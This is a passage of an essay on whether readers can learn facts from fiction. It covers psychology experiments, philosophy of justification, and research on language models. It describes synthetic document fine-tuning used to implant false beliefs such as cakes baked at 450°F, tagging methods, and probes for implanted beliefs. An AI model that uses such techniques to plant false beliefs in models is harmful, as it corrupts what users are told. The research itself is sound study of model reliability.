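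People may also use what they remember from fiction without having decided to believe it. *Imagine this* (May 2026), which Duke University lists among Elizabeth Marsh's articles, reports that people draw on memories of fiction to imagine events they have never experienced. Someone who has never been in a courtroom may picture a trial by recalling one from a film. If they then use that picture to judge how trials usually go, they are relying on the filmmakers, even if they don't realize it.

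### The argument from credulity

These experiments invite an argument that nobody can learn facts from fiction:

1. Readers accept false claims in stories about as readily as true ones.
2. Whether a reader believes a claim therefore has little to do with whether it is true.
3. When a reader's belief is true, it is therefore true by luck.
4. Someone whose belief is true by luck does not have knowledge.
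5. Readers therefore do not gain knowledge of facts from fiction, even when what they believe is true.

Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti quote Friend's claim that readers engaged with a story tend to believe what they read "regardless of its veracity".

The first step goes a little beyond the evidence. Correct and incorrect statements both affected readers' answers, but the experimenters had chosen plausible errors, and nobody has shown that readers would accept just anything. The third step is weaker still, because it leaves out the author. Byatt did not get the date of the Fabians' split right by accident, so someone who believes every word of *The Children's Book* has a belief about that date that depends on the facts, even without exercising any judgment.

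That reply doesn't help someone who believes every novel equally. Such a reader is lucky to have picked up Byatt rather than a careless novelist. Whether this kind of luck prevents knowledge is a separate question, and philosophers often appeal to safety when arguing that it can.

### Whether readers believed anything

One could also resist the argument by denying that the participants in these experiments formed beliefs at all, in which case the experiments don't show that readers' beliefs are unreliable. Edgar Dubourg and Nicolas Baumard, whom Currie and colleagues quote, think it "more reasonable to conclude" for now that fictions have no impact on beliefs.

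Ichino and Currie point out that in other experiments of this kind people went back to their earlier opinions within days or even hours. Green and Brock questioned people straight after a distressing story, so the answers may have reflected a passing mood. Currie and colleagues add that someone who calls the world dangerous is often expressing pessimism rather than making a factual judgment about risk.

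Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti reply that a belief does not have to last, since people sometimes form one and give it up later in the same conversation. They compare the experiments with research on dating couples, in which people's opinions of their own relationships changed with the style of the questions. We could say that these people never had the opinions they reported, or equally that they had them and changed their minds. The readers' lack of good evidence does not show that they had no belief either, since many superstitions and prejudices also lack good evidence, and we ordinarily call those beliefs.

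Mood could plausibly explain the answers about the dangers of shopping malls, but not those about sextants, since no mood would make someone think that sailors navigate by the stars with a compass. When people say that they knew the answer before the experiment, it is natural to conclude that they believe it. This is a reply to a skeptic who could say that people taking a test write down the first answer that comes to mind.

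Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti are mainly interested in what we can learn from these states about belief in general. Some philosophers hold that a belief, unlike a wish or a daydream, aims at truth. This would explain why people decide whether to believe that it is raining by asking whether it is raining. But many beliefs form without such deliberation, so defenders of the view have to explain how these aim at truth too. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen answers that even careful thinkers are subject to bias and inattention, so truth has only a weak influence on all beliefs, whether or not they are formed deliberately.

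Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti argue that truth has even less influence on what absorbed readers believe, so there is no minimum level of influence that all beliefs share. Steglich-Petersen replies that they overestimate truth's influence in ordinary cases. If readers give up their new opinions within days, truth may also be influencing them, only later. The two sides disagree about what makes something a belief, but neither claims that the participants were careful.

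Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti consider whether the participants were taking the author's word, as Stock says readers may. They answer that the participants could not have been justified in this, because the experimenters had told them that the stories were fiction and, in Marsh and Fazio's case, might contain errors. They apply this conclusion only to the experiments, not to everyone who takes a novelist's word.

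### Safety and competence

A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. To test this, philosophers consider situations only slightly different from the actual one, in which the person forms a belief in the same way. If the person would have been wrong in many of them, the belief is unsafe, even if it is true.

The participants who read the word "sextant" formed a true belief or confirmed one they already had. Although the name of the instrument could not easily have been different, they could easily have received the other version of the story, and anyone who learned the answer from that version would have come away believing that the instrument was a compass. To judge whether a participant could easily have been wrong, we therefore also have to consider the other answers they might have reached in the same way. By this standard, a participant who relied entirely on the story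 was like the driver who happens to look at the one real barn among the fakes.

Readers outside the laboratory are usually in a different position, because publishers don't print a false fact in half the copies of a novel. Mantel checked the record for *Wolf Hall*, so a reader who learns the name of Cromwell's father from it could not easily have been wrong about the name, at least if we consider only situations in which that person reads *Wolf Hall*. The belief is less secure if the reader might just as easily have picked up a careless novel and believed it just as firmly.

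In *Believing in Stories*, Friend answers the argument from credulity by appealing to readers' competence and vigilance. A competence is an ability to get things right reliably in suitable conditions. A birdwatcher may be able to tell finches from sparrows in daylight but not at dusk, and mistakes at dusk do not show that the daytime judgments are guesses. Similarly, a reader may be able to tell which claims to accept in a certain kind of book, and may gain knowledge by using that ability, even if other readers, or the same reader with another kind of book, would go wrong.

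Research on children suggests that the relevant abilities begin to develop early. Caren Walker, Alison Gopnik and Patricia Ganea found in 2015 that children are more likely to apply what they learn from a story to the real world when the story is realistic than when it is fantastic. David Rapp and colleagues (2014) found something similar in adults, who relied less on false information when the story had an unrealistic setting. Both results count against the idea that people believe whatever they read. But Currie and colleagues cite a review by Hopkins and Weisberg (2016), which found that stories with humanlike animals and objects seem to make children mistakenly attribute human qualities to real whales, birds, trains and even stones.

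A sensitivity to realism would not have helped Marsh and Fazio's participants, because a compass is as realistic as a sextant. Their experiments suggest that readers are poor at catching errors sentence by sentence, even when they know the facts. If readers have a competence that gives them knowledge, it is more likely the ability to choose which books to trust, and about what. For example, a reader who knows that Mantel is careful about names can read *Wolf Hall* without questioning every name in it. The reader still has to watch for signs that this trust is misplaced, such as an anachronism or an afterword in which the author admits to inventing the names.

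### How audiences check

In *Trust but verify?*, Bartsch, Mares and colleagues interviewed 59 people in Germany about how they decide what to believe from novels, films, television and video games. Twenty-nine were members of the general public. Fifteen had jobs that often feature in fiction, such as police work and medicine, and another fifteen were scientists, teachers, journalists and others who work with information. Each interview lasted about 45 minutes.

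According to Bartsch and colleagues, people must first give a story provisional trust to follow it at all. They may then become vigilant, and check the content or consider whether its makers are likely to know the subject. Bartsch and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Alvin Goldman and call an accurate claim "weak" knowledge when someone has accepted it without checking. "Strong" knowledge also requires good reasons for the belief.

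Many interviewees did check, using Google and Wikipedia, reading reviews, or asking someone who knew the subject. One discussed historical series with colleagues and a son. Another trusted the thriller writer Frederick Forsyth because he had been a journalist and an intelligence agent. People also judged whole works by a few details they knew about. One stopped believing a mountaineering film after noticing the wrong knot in a rope. Another reasoned that if some details were right, "the rest will be fine as well".

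Some of these methods are better than others. Forsyth's career is a reason to trust him about espionage, because it gave him the opportunity to learn about it. The knot is a reason to doubt the film's other climbing scenes, since a knowledgeable adviser would probably have corrected it. It is much weaker evidence about the region's weather or history. The counts of cardiac arrests on television show the risk of assuming that the rest is accurate, since a series can use the right drugs and still greatly exaggerate how many patients survive. One person relied on the choice of actors, reasoning that some are too knowledgeable to appear in a bad film.

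Most people in the study checked claims when a subject interested them, when something seemed wrong, or when a story frightened them, rather than routinely. One looked up whether an economic crisis could really end the world. So people are least likely to check dull, plausible details, which are the kind of claim that Marsh and Fazio put in their stories.

The interviews record what people say they do, and probably make them seem more careful than they are. Bartsch and colleagues deliberately included many experts and say their sample cannot show how common checking is. Currie and colleagues also cite research in which people were often unaware of how much fiction influenced them, or reluctant to admit it, but readily believed it influenced others.

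People cannot check a claim they have not noticed. In *The Trade between Fiction and Reality*, Huemer and colleagues argue that readers take more from stories without noticing than by conscious choice. In one of their examples, from the philosopher Adriana Clavel-Vazquez, audiences readily side with immoral male heroes but find it harder to side with immoral heroines. Because writers create fewer such heroines, audiences' expectations about women become more entrenched, even though perhaps no story contains a sentence about what women are like that a reader could question.

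Huemer and colleagues think readers who know about smuggling can reduce its influence on them. Marsh and Fazio's results suggest that general awareness will not help much, at least with factual claims, since readers they warned repeated as many of the stories' errors as unwarned readers. Examining each sentence for errors did help, but hardly anyone would read a novel that way, and it would not reveal a bias that no single sentence expresses.

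### Having good grounds and using them

The experiments show how people come to believe things, but whether they are entitled to a belief depends on what evidence they have. Philosophers distinguish between having good grounds for a belief and believing it because of those grounds. A juror who has heard conclusive evidence of guilt has good grounds to convict, even if the juror ignores that evidence and votes to convict because the defendant looks dishonest. The verdict is then correct, but the juror hasn't based it on those grounds.

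Suppose two readers of *Wolf Hall* both know that Mantel follows the historical record. Both believe that Cromwell's father was named Walter, one because Mantel is careful about such things and the other only because the opening scene is so vivid. They have the same evidence, so they are equally entitled to the belief. But the second reader would have believed an invented name just as readily, and on most accounts does not know that the name was Walter.

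We could distinguish the two readers by telling them that Mantel had made up the names. The first would stop believing that Cromwell's father was called Walter, while the second might go on believing it. Marsh and Fazio ran a milder version of this test when they warned participants, and their results suggest that many were like the second reader. Another experiment by Green, published in 2004, suggests the same. Participants read about a gay man who encounters homophobia at a reunion of his college fraternity. Absorbed readers found the story more realistic and agreed more with what it implied, but finding it realistic was not related to agreeing with it. We would expect the two to be related if people had been persuaded because they judged the story true to life.

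Even so, readers can rely on their grounds for trust without thinking about them. People who look at a station clock don't usually consider whether it is reliable, but they would stop trusting it if they saw that it had not moved for ten minutes. A reader absorbed in *Wolf Hall* may likewise rely on Mantel's research without ever thinking about it, provided the reader would become suspicious on learning that she had done none. The experiments do not show how many readers of novels are like this, because the participants knew nothing about the authors that could have given them a reason for trust.

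Credulity therefore does not take away a reader's existing entitlement to a belief. A credulous reader who knows how Mantel works can also correct the problem by thinking about why the name is likely to be accurate. A reader with no evidence about the author, the genre or the subject could not do this, and was never entitled to the belief, however carefully they read.

After a few weeks, both readers may have forgotten where they learned the name. The reader who had good grounds can still be entitled to believe it, just as most people are entitled to their belief about which ocean is the largest even though they can't say where they learned it. Philosophers disagree about the other reader. Some think that seeming to remember a fact is itself a reason to believe it. If they are right, someone who believed an unsupported claim in a novel could become entitled to believe it just by forgetting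 where it came from. It seems more plausible that memory can preserve a justification but not create one, although someone who has forgotten the source may be unable to tell whether their belief was ever justified.

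## Language models trained on text marked as false or invented

People can still use a name after forgetting where they learned it. Training a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces a similar result on a much larger scale. The model learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. The training program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual next word more probable. If the finished model can name Thomas Cromwell's father, its weights need not record whether the name came from a biography or from *Wolf Hall*.

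Language models have long been trained on novels. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, explain that OpenAI trained its first GPT model on about seven thousand novels and Google trained BERT, an early model that fills in missing words, on the same novels and English Wikipedia. They also cite Alex Reisner's 2023 finding in *The Atlantic* that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. Roland and So compared a BERT trained on Wikipedia alone with one trained on Wikipedia and novels, and concluded that fiction mainly gives models the ability to make up plausible people.

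That conclusion concerns characters and voice, and leaves open what happens to the background claims in a novel. A model that learned about Waterloo Station from Doyle might also have learned from him that snakes climb bell ropes. Leakage occurs when a model treats a claim as true of the real world even though the claim was presented to it only in fiction, in pretense or as a premise to suppose. Answering questions about Raskolnikov is not leakage, because it only requires knowing what is true in *Crime and Punishment*.

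Leakage is hard to study with real novels because most of what is in a famous novel also appears in reviews, study guides and history books, so researchers make up their own texts. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) built a collection of documents to study how models memorize facts rather than exact wording. The documents look like web pages but describe fictional events, and they come with questions about those events. Since the events never happened, a model that reliably answers the questions must have learned the answers from the documents.

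### Teaching a model to bake cakes at 450 degrees

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, went further and tried to make models believe false claims about the real world. Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, has three steps:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim is true.
2. Have a language model write 40,000 documents that fit this description, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers.
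3. Train a finished chatbot further on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

Most experiments used copies of Meta's chatbot Llama 3.3 70B, each of which learned one false claim. The 24 claims fell into four groups. Egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradict basic knowledge. Subtle claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, sound plausible but are wrong on inspection. The other two groups are false news from before the model's original training data ends and false news from after it.

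One model learned the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). The researchers then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. They used a second model to classify the answers as fitting the false claim or the true one. The experiments counted a model as believing a claim if its answers fitted that claim. By this measure, the trained models usually believed the claims they had learned, except for some of the egregious ones.

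Telling the models that they had just been trained on something false, and should answer from first principles, lowered their belief in it only slightly. Longer reasoning did not consistently lower it either. In experiments with Qwen3-32B, which reasons before answering, the reasoning switched sides in at most about 10% of cases. In one transcript, the model described 350°F as common advice but still chose 450°F.

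### Warnings and pretense

Slocum and colleagues then repeated the training with warnings attached to the documents. In one version, every document opened with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make language models "believe something false". In another, a longer preamble also summarized the false description and identified which parts were false. In a third, the warning introduced a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

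The warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. Yet when the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and identified the documents as false. The experiments do not show whether the models fail to use this ability during training or use it and absorb the claims regardless.

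Telling a model to pretend had a much larger effect. The researchers trained the model on conversations between a user and an assistant, each with an instruction that gave the false description, labeled it false, and added that the model "must pretend as if these facts are true". When they removed the instruction and asked questions normally, the model no longer answered as if the claims were true.

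This version differed from the first two in format as well as in wording, so Slocum and colleagues also tried warnings in conversations and pretending in documents:

| | Documents | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as false | Less belief in egregious claims, little or no change for plausible ones | Less belief in egregious claims, no change for plausible ones |
| Told to pretend | No belief in egregious claims, and much less belief on one test | No belief in any group of claims |

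Pretending in documents made a large difference on one test, in which the model reads full descriptions of the true world and the false one and chooses which is more likely. Only the combination of pretending and conversation prevented belief completely.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that an instruction to pretend makes training affect a part of the model that handles role-play, rather than its ordinary answers. There may be a simpler explanation. The instruction contains the whole false description, so a chatbot told to pretend can already give the answers it is being trained to give, which leaves little for training to change.

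On either explanation, pretending should prevent a model from learning true claims as well as false ones. Training a model to treat all of *Wolf Hall* as make-believe might protect it from Mantel's inventions, but might also prevent it from learning from the book that Cromwell's father was named Walter. Readers who export with care accept only some of a novel's claims. A model can't make that selection by pretending, and the warnings largely failed to prevent belief in anything plausible.

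### Labels for sources

A model could be more selective by learning which sources are reliable. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models may learn this during training and then learn more from documents that look trustworthy.

Slocum and colleagues tested for such an effect by rewriting their documents to attribute the claims to real, respected people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The attribution made no difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the reason is unclear. Belief depended much more on whether the documents were consistent with the false description and stated the claim directly.

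These changes affected only the names inside documents, late in a model's training. A label attached to every document from the start might teach the model more. According to *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), models learn more efficiently when each document begins with its web address. A site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, works about as well as the full address, but the suffix alone, such as .org, does much worse. The paper suggests that models may learn which sources are useful and prioritize them, or may only learn to group similar documents, without learning anything about their quality.

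Other labels have helped less consistently. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) with web addresses did as well on general tests as one trained on 100 billion without them. Labels for quality, topic and format brought no noticeable improvement. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that fine-grained quality scores can help as much as web addresses, but that coarse labels don't help.

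"Fiction" would be a coarse label, because it groups Hilary Mantel with Seth Grahame-Smith, whose Abraham Lincoln hunts vampires. A web address is more specific, like an author's name. Human readers, too, often learn more from knowing who wrote a novel than from knowing that it is a novel. But the experiments with labels measured how efficiently models learned, not whether they discounted claims from poor sources. A model could use web addresses to learn faster and still treat claims from the least reliable sites as true.

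Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, show that tagging training documents can sometimes limit a model's belief in a false claim to when the tag is present. They trained models on documents about false facts, each preceded by a tag stating the fact. They wanted the models to act on a false fact when it appeared in the tag and ignore it otherwise. They tried three learning rates, which set how strongly each example changes the weights. At the lowest, belief rose only when the tag was present. With the same tags but two and four times that rate, the models came to believe the facts without the tag as well.

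### Hogwarts and orrenite

Training on false documents can also affect how a model treats things that the documents never mention. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), by Peter Nutter and colleagues, reports that finished chatbots trained in this way come to credit fabricated or fictional things as real, which the paper calls "reality drift". To measure it, researchers ask a model whether something is real or fictional, write "It is" as the start of the answer, and look at the probabilities of the next word. The score for a thing e is:

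p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

A score near 1 means the model strongly favors "real", and a score near 0 means it strongly favors "fictional". Sutradhar and Roger applied this test to versions of Qwen3-8B, averaging over three wordings of the question and three sets of instructions. They used 24 famous fictional things, such as Hogwarts and Sherlock Holmes, and 24 invented for the test, such as a mineral called orrenite. They paired each with a real counterpart of a similar kind, such as Hogwarts with Eton College, Holmes with Arthur Conan Doyle, and an invented novel called *Ashes of Corrindale* with *Wolf Hall*.

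The separation in the table is the average score for the real things minus the average score for the fictional ones. A model that always told them apart with certainty would have a separation of 1.

| Further training | Famous fiction: average score | Famous fiction: separation | New inventions: average score | New inventions: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
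| One false fact, no tag (average of 25 models) | 0.063 | 0.925 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| About 1,000 facts, each with a tag | 0.009 | 0.985 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

Learning a single false fact raised the models' average score for newly invented things from under 1% to about 34%. That average was still on the "fictional" side, but much less firmly. Scores for real things hardly changed, so the gap between real and invented things shrank because the invented ones scored higher.

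Hogwarts was much less affected than orrenite, probably because so much text discusses Hogwarts as fiction. A model has no such evidence about a mineral that nobody had mentioned before. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference without any training. In that study, 21 models judged true statements after reading a list of other statements. The models generally gave up more of the true statements they had previously accepted after reading about unfamiliar invented places and medicines than after reading statements drawn from well-known fiction. If the same holds for training, a minor character in an obscure historical novel is more likely than Holmes to be mistaken for a real person.

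The stage of training also matters. Companies first train a base model on text and then turn it into a chatbot through further training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* describes training the base model on the false documents and adding the resulting change in weights to the finished chatbot. This caused much less reality drift than training the chatbot directly. Novels are normally part of the base model's training text, so experiments on finished chatbots may exaggerate how far novels blur the line between real and fictional things. They may exaggerate the leakage of particular claims less, since this technique is meant to preserve the implanted belief.

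### Holding a model to a reader's standard

The warnings that Slocum and colleagues used gave stronger reasons for doubt than Stokke's default defeater for fiction. The short warning was a reason to think the document contained a falsehood. The longer preamble identified the falsehood, so it was a rebutting defeater as well as an undercutting one. Someone who read thousands of documents marked this way and had no other evidence for the claim would not be entitled to believe it. By the same standard, a model's continued belief in methane-absorbing Roman concrete after all those warnings is unwarranted.

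The documents without warnings are a harder case. A person who found the same claim in thousands of news articles, textbooks and academic papers would have good reason to accept it, and might never discover that they all derived from one invented description. Like the reader who trusted Gore Vidal about Lincoln, that person would have a false but justified belief. When asked, the original Llama model rated the documents on most of the claims as highly synthetic, which is some reason for doubt. But machine-written text can still be accurate, so this is a much weaker reason than an outright statement that the text is false.

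The warnings worked best on false claims about gravity, a subject on which the model already had overwhelming evidence. They made almost no difference for plausible false news, where a warning should matter more because a reader may have little else to go on. The probability that the original model gave to a false claim mattered more than the warnings. It predicted fairly well whether the training would succeed, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most tests.

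General warnings did not help Marsh and Fazio's readers either, but checking every sentence did. Ordinary training does not include such a check, although the models in Slocum and colleagues' experiments could identify the false documents when asked.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A model usually has other evidence about a claim in a novel. Training text that includes *Crime and Punishment* probably also includes memoirs and travel writing about Russia. If these confirm that people drank tea from glasses, the model's belief can be well supported even if the novel provides no evidence. No accurate source could confirm the claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted, because those claims were false. Their results therefore apply best to details that appear in one novel and nowhere else. But a novel may mention such a detail only once, whereas the models typically adopted the implanted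 beliefs after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

Agreement among many texts is good evidence only if they are at least partly independent. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) examined how models respond to unsupported medical claims. When asked directly about the evidence, general-purpose models denied the claims in 85% of responses and supported them in 10%. But models appeared more likely to repeat a claim when a larger share of the relevant documents in their training data supported it. If a hundred websites copy a mistake about a drug from one medical thriller, they give the model a hundred more examples to learn from without adding any evidence that the claim is true.

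Training also differs from reading, because a reader can understand a sentence while suspending judgment about it. Training makes a document's words more probable whether or not they are true, so a model that has learned to predict a false document has met the training objective. If being justified means weighing evidence and responding to it, it is doubtful that anything in this process deserves blame for ignoring a warning that the document is false.

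Philosophers who tie justification to reliability can avoid this problem, since they ask only whether a process tends to produce true beliefs. If training instills plausible claims just as readily from documents marked as false as from unmarked ones, it is unreliable wherever the marked documents are common. This criticism applies even if the model had no choice about what it learned, and developers can act on it by changing the training text or method.

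Both approaches assume that a model has beliefs to evaluate, which is disputed. Sutradhar and Roger use "belief" to mean that a model behaves as if it believed something. Dies and colleagues describe the criteria for beliefs in language models as underdeveloped. Successful training does not settle the question, because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, finding out whether synthetic documents have implanted a belief takes essentially the same methods as finding out whether an ordinary model has one.

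Slocum and colleagues examined the models' internal activity as well as their answers. They trained probes, simple classifiers applied to that activity, to tell true statements from false ones. These probes classified most of the implanted claims as true. A stricter kind of probe could still identify most of them as false, but it missed all of the false news from after the model's training data ended and three of the five earlier news items. This probe partly detected a resemblance to hypothetical statements, which might mean that the model was supposing some of the claims rather than believing them. It might also reflect quirks of the documents, which used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do.

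A model's behavior can be just as ambiguous as evidence of what it believes. The model that learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated it. Psychologists and philosophers similarly disagree about whether people who repeat a story's errors on a test really believe them. We might ask a person again after a few weeks, but a model's weights stay the same until somebody retrains it, so it may go on using the false law for one kind of question and rejecting it for another.

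## Judging a model's answer after it has read a story

A model's weights may not record whether a claim came from a novel. But a user can paste a chapter of one into the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. The model then has the source, often with a title or other sign that it is fiction. If the user then asks about the real world, a good answer depends on what the chapter supports, as it does for a human reader.

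### Two separate faults

A model answers about the wrong world if it says what is true in the story when the user asked what is true in reality, or the reverse. Suppose a user asks how the snake in "The Speckled Band" got back to Dr. Roylott, and the model replies that snakes can't climb loose ropes. That may be true of real snakes, but the user asked what happens in Doyle's story.

A model asserts something without adequate grounds when it answers about the right world but has too little evidence to state the answer as fact. The answer may still be true. Suppose a model's only information about Thomas Cromwell's family is an unlabeled passage of fiction, which happens to come from *Wolf Hall*. If the model states as fact that Cromwell's father was named Walter, it is right, but it would have given the name just as confidently if the passage had come from a novel that disregarded the historical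 record.

Leakage, in which a model treats a claim it found only in fiction as true of the real world, is not always a fault. A person may be entitled to believe a date learned from a careful historical novel. A model that takes the date from the same novel deserves criticism only if its grounds are worse than the person's.

The next four examples apply the philosophers' rules to imagined conversations. They are applications, not findings from experiments. Four questions help with each:

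- Did the user ask about the story or about reality?
- Does the claim concern the setting, or invented characters and events?
- Does the genre give readers reason to expect accuracy about such claims?
- What other evidence does the model have?

### A date from Byatt

The prompt contains the title and author of *The Children's Book* and the novel's sentence dating the Fabian Society's split from the Fellowship of the New Life to 1884. The user asks when the split really happened. In this example, we assume the model's training text covered the Fabians and other British socialists of the period but never gave this date, so the novel is its only source.

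The question is about reality, and the date comes from a historical novel's background claim about a real organization. By Stokke's standard, a human reader who knew this and had the model's general information about the period would have enough reason to believe the date. A good answer would be that the split happened in 1884, according to A. S. Byatt's historical novel *The Children's Book*.

The attribution matters because users need different amounts of evidence. Someone doing a crossword can accept the date, while someone writing a history of the Fabians should check it. Answering only "1884" would be justified, but the historian would not know to check it. If the model had also learned the date from encyclopedias, as most large models probably have, it could give the date alone, and citing only the novel would make the evidence seem weaker than it is.

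Answering "I don't know" would never give anyone a false belief, but it would be a mistake because it withholds a date for which the model has good evidence. In the earlier made-up figures for medical drama, a claim about a drug had about a 90% chance of being true. A model that refused to repeat any such claim would withhold about nine truths for every falsehood it avoided.

If the passage has no title and could come from an alternative history, the model should instead answer that the passage gives the date as 1884 but seems to be fiction, and that it can't confirm the date.

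### A village near Onitsha

In *Things Fall Apart*, a novel about the Igbo people of Nigeria, Chinua Achebe places the invented village of Umuofia near the real city of Onitsha. Friend uses the example to show that even a realistic novel can alter a country's geography. A user might paste in a chapter, mention an upcoming trip to Nigeria, and ask how to get from Onitsha to Umuofia.

The traveler is asking about the real world, so the model should answer that Onitsha is a real city but Umuofia is fictional. Onitsha is part of the novel's real setting and appears on maps. Umuofia is the home of invented characters, and realist novelists often invent villages for such characters. If the model had no other information about either place, it should say that the novel puts Umuofia near Onitsha and that the village may be invented.

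An attribution can mislead if it leaves out the kind of source. The statement "According to Achebe, Umuofia is near Onitsha" is accurate, but a reader who doesn't know that Achebe was writing fiction might think Umuofia is a real place, so the model has to say that the book is a novel.

The model would also be wrong to tell the user that the novel is no guide to Nigeria because its village is invented. On Friend's account, adding Umuofia to the map excludes from the story only the real facts that conflict with it. Suppose the user asks whether Igbo hosts traditionally offered kola nuts to their guests. A man in the novel does so. He is invented, but the custom is part of the setting, and Achebe, who grew up near Onitsha, was in a good position to know about it. The model can answer yes, naming the novel if it has no better source. A model that ignored every sentence about an invented person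 would miss this evidence of the custom.

### A cure in a fantasy

A healer in an imaginary fantasy novel cures a fever with foxglove tea, and the user asks whether the tea would work for a real fever. Fantasy gives readers little reason to expect accurate medicine, and the model has strong evidence of its own, since foxglove is a real plant and is poisonous. The model should say that the tea would not help and could be fatal.

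Attributing a claim to the story doesn't always answer the user's question. If the user asks whether foxglove tea cures fevers in reality, "In the story, foxglove tea cures fevers" is true and well supported, but it only answers a question about the story, and the user might take it as encouragement to drink the tea. If the user asks only what the healer used, "foxglove tea" is the correct answer, and refusing would be a mistake.

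If the healer had used willow bark to relieve pain, the model could say that willow bark contains a substance related to aspirin. The evidence for that answer would come from pharmacology. Jones's phrase "fiction suggests – real world attests" fits this case, because the novel only raised the question.

A medical report normally gives much better grounds for belief than a fantasy, but even a report can't justify every claim. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in real clinical trial reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. They then asked nine models whether, given these reports, the treatment did better or worse than the alternative. Across 809 altered cases, the models mostly accepted the reports and gave confident answers without caveats.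 Even when the instructions encouraged skepticism, the substitutions raised each model's use of the answer "uncertain" by less than 13 percentage points on average.

The models treated made-up words and poisons in much the same way, which is hard to defend. An unfamiliar word could be the name of a new drug, so a trial report is a good reason to believe it works. But a model already has overwhelming evidence against using mustard gas as a treatment. The best defense of the models' answers is that "given these studies" could be asking only what the reports found. If so, a model could state the finding, attribute it to the reports, and add that mustard gas is a poison.

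### Supposing that Caesar died in 43 BCE

If a user writes, "Suppose Caesar died in 43 BCE," and later asks when he actually died, the correct answer is still 44 BCE. Unlike the newspaper report in Stokke's example, the supposition is no reason to doubt this date, because the user did not claim it was true and could just as easily have supposed any other year.

This does not depend on whether the model knows the right date. If a user asks a model with no records of Putney to suppose that the village's blacksmith in 1500 was named Robert, the model gains no evidence about the real blacksmith's name, even if it was Robert. A historical novel that named the blacksmith might provide a little evidence, since its author may have looked him up.

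Users sometimes reveal what they believe when they ask a model to suppose something. "Suppose Caesar had survived the stabbing" suggests that the user thinks someone stabbed him. A model could treat this as weak evidence of a stabbing, much as readers infer from *Anna Karenina* that Tolstoy believed there were doorbells. But the evidence comes from what the user takes for granted, not from the supposition itself.

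If the user asks how old Caesar would have been, the model should use the supposed date. Caesar was born in July 100 BCE, so he would have been 56 if he had died in March 43 BCE. Replying with 55, his actual age at death, would answer a question the user did not ask. When it is unclear whether the user means the real date or the supposed one, the model can give both ages and say which is which.

Models sometimes reject a premise that they should use. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) gives an example in which researchers told a version of Mistral-7B that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey lives in China, and asked who lives in Russia. They instructed the model to answer from this context, but it replied that Li Wei does not live in Russia, because the name is Chinese.

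### How often models rely on fiction

In *The SMeL Test* (2025), Ahdritz and Kleiman ran the experiment closest to the Byatt example. They made up government agencies, crimes and natural disasters so that no model could already have information about them. They had a language model write about each one in the style of various sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a fan fiction website. In one story, a mother trying to get care for her son recalls reading that a federal institute has a budget of $9.5 billion.

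In the first task, the story was the only relevant source for a factual question. In the second, an encyclopedia article gave a slightly different answer. In the third, the model wrote a factual summary using both sources. In all three tasks, models had instructions to discard less trustworthy sources. The table gives results for four of the ten models.

| Model | Answered from fan fiction alone | Wrong when *Britannica* disagreed | Used the fan fiction in a summary |
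|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 7% | 7% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 3% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 | 99.8% | 14% | 79% |

All ten models relied on the story at least 71% of the time when they had no better source. With *Britannica* available, they gave the wrong answer or none in 2% to 33% of cases, so they did distinguish between the sources. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

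A careful human reader would not have accepted the institute's budget from that story, because the author is unknown, the number would be easy to invent, and the reader has no other evidence that the institute exists. The answers therefore usually lacked adequate grounds. GPT-4o and o3 also answered at least 99% of the time whether the only source was fan fiction, an anonymous forum, or an unattributed conspiratorial document. We would expect more variation if their answers had depended on how reliable the source was.

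A model can identify a source correctly and still misuse it, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in one summary. Its reasoning while planning the summary described fan fiction as "creative writing, not a factual source", but the finished summary mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the story. The summary said the agency "may" run such a program but did not tell readers that the idea came from the story.

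*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) also found that when sources in a prompt disagreed, 13 models followed a consistent ranking of credibility, but repeating a claim could reverse their preference. Repetition within one novel adds no evidence, so a model with this weakness could accept a detail just because several characters mention it.

### Stories, role-play and games

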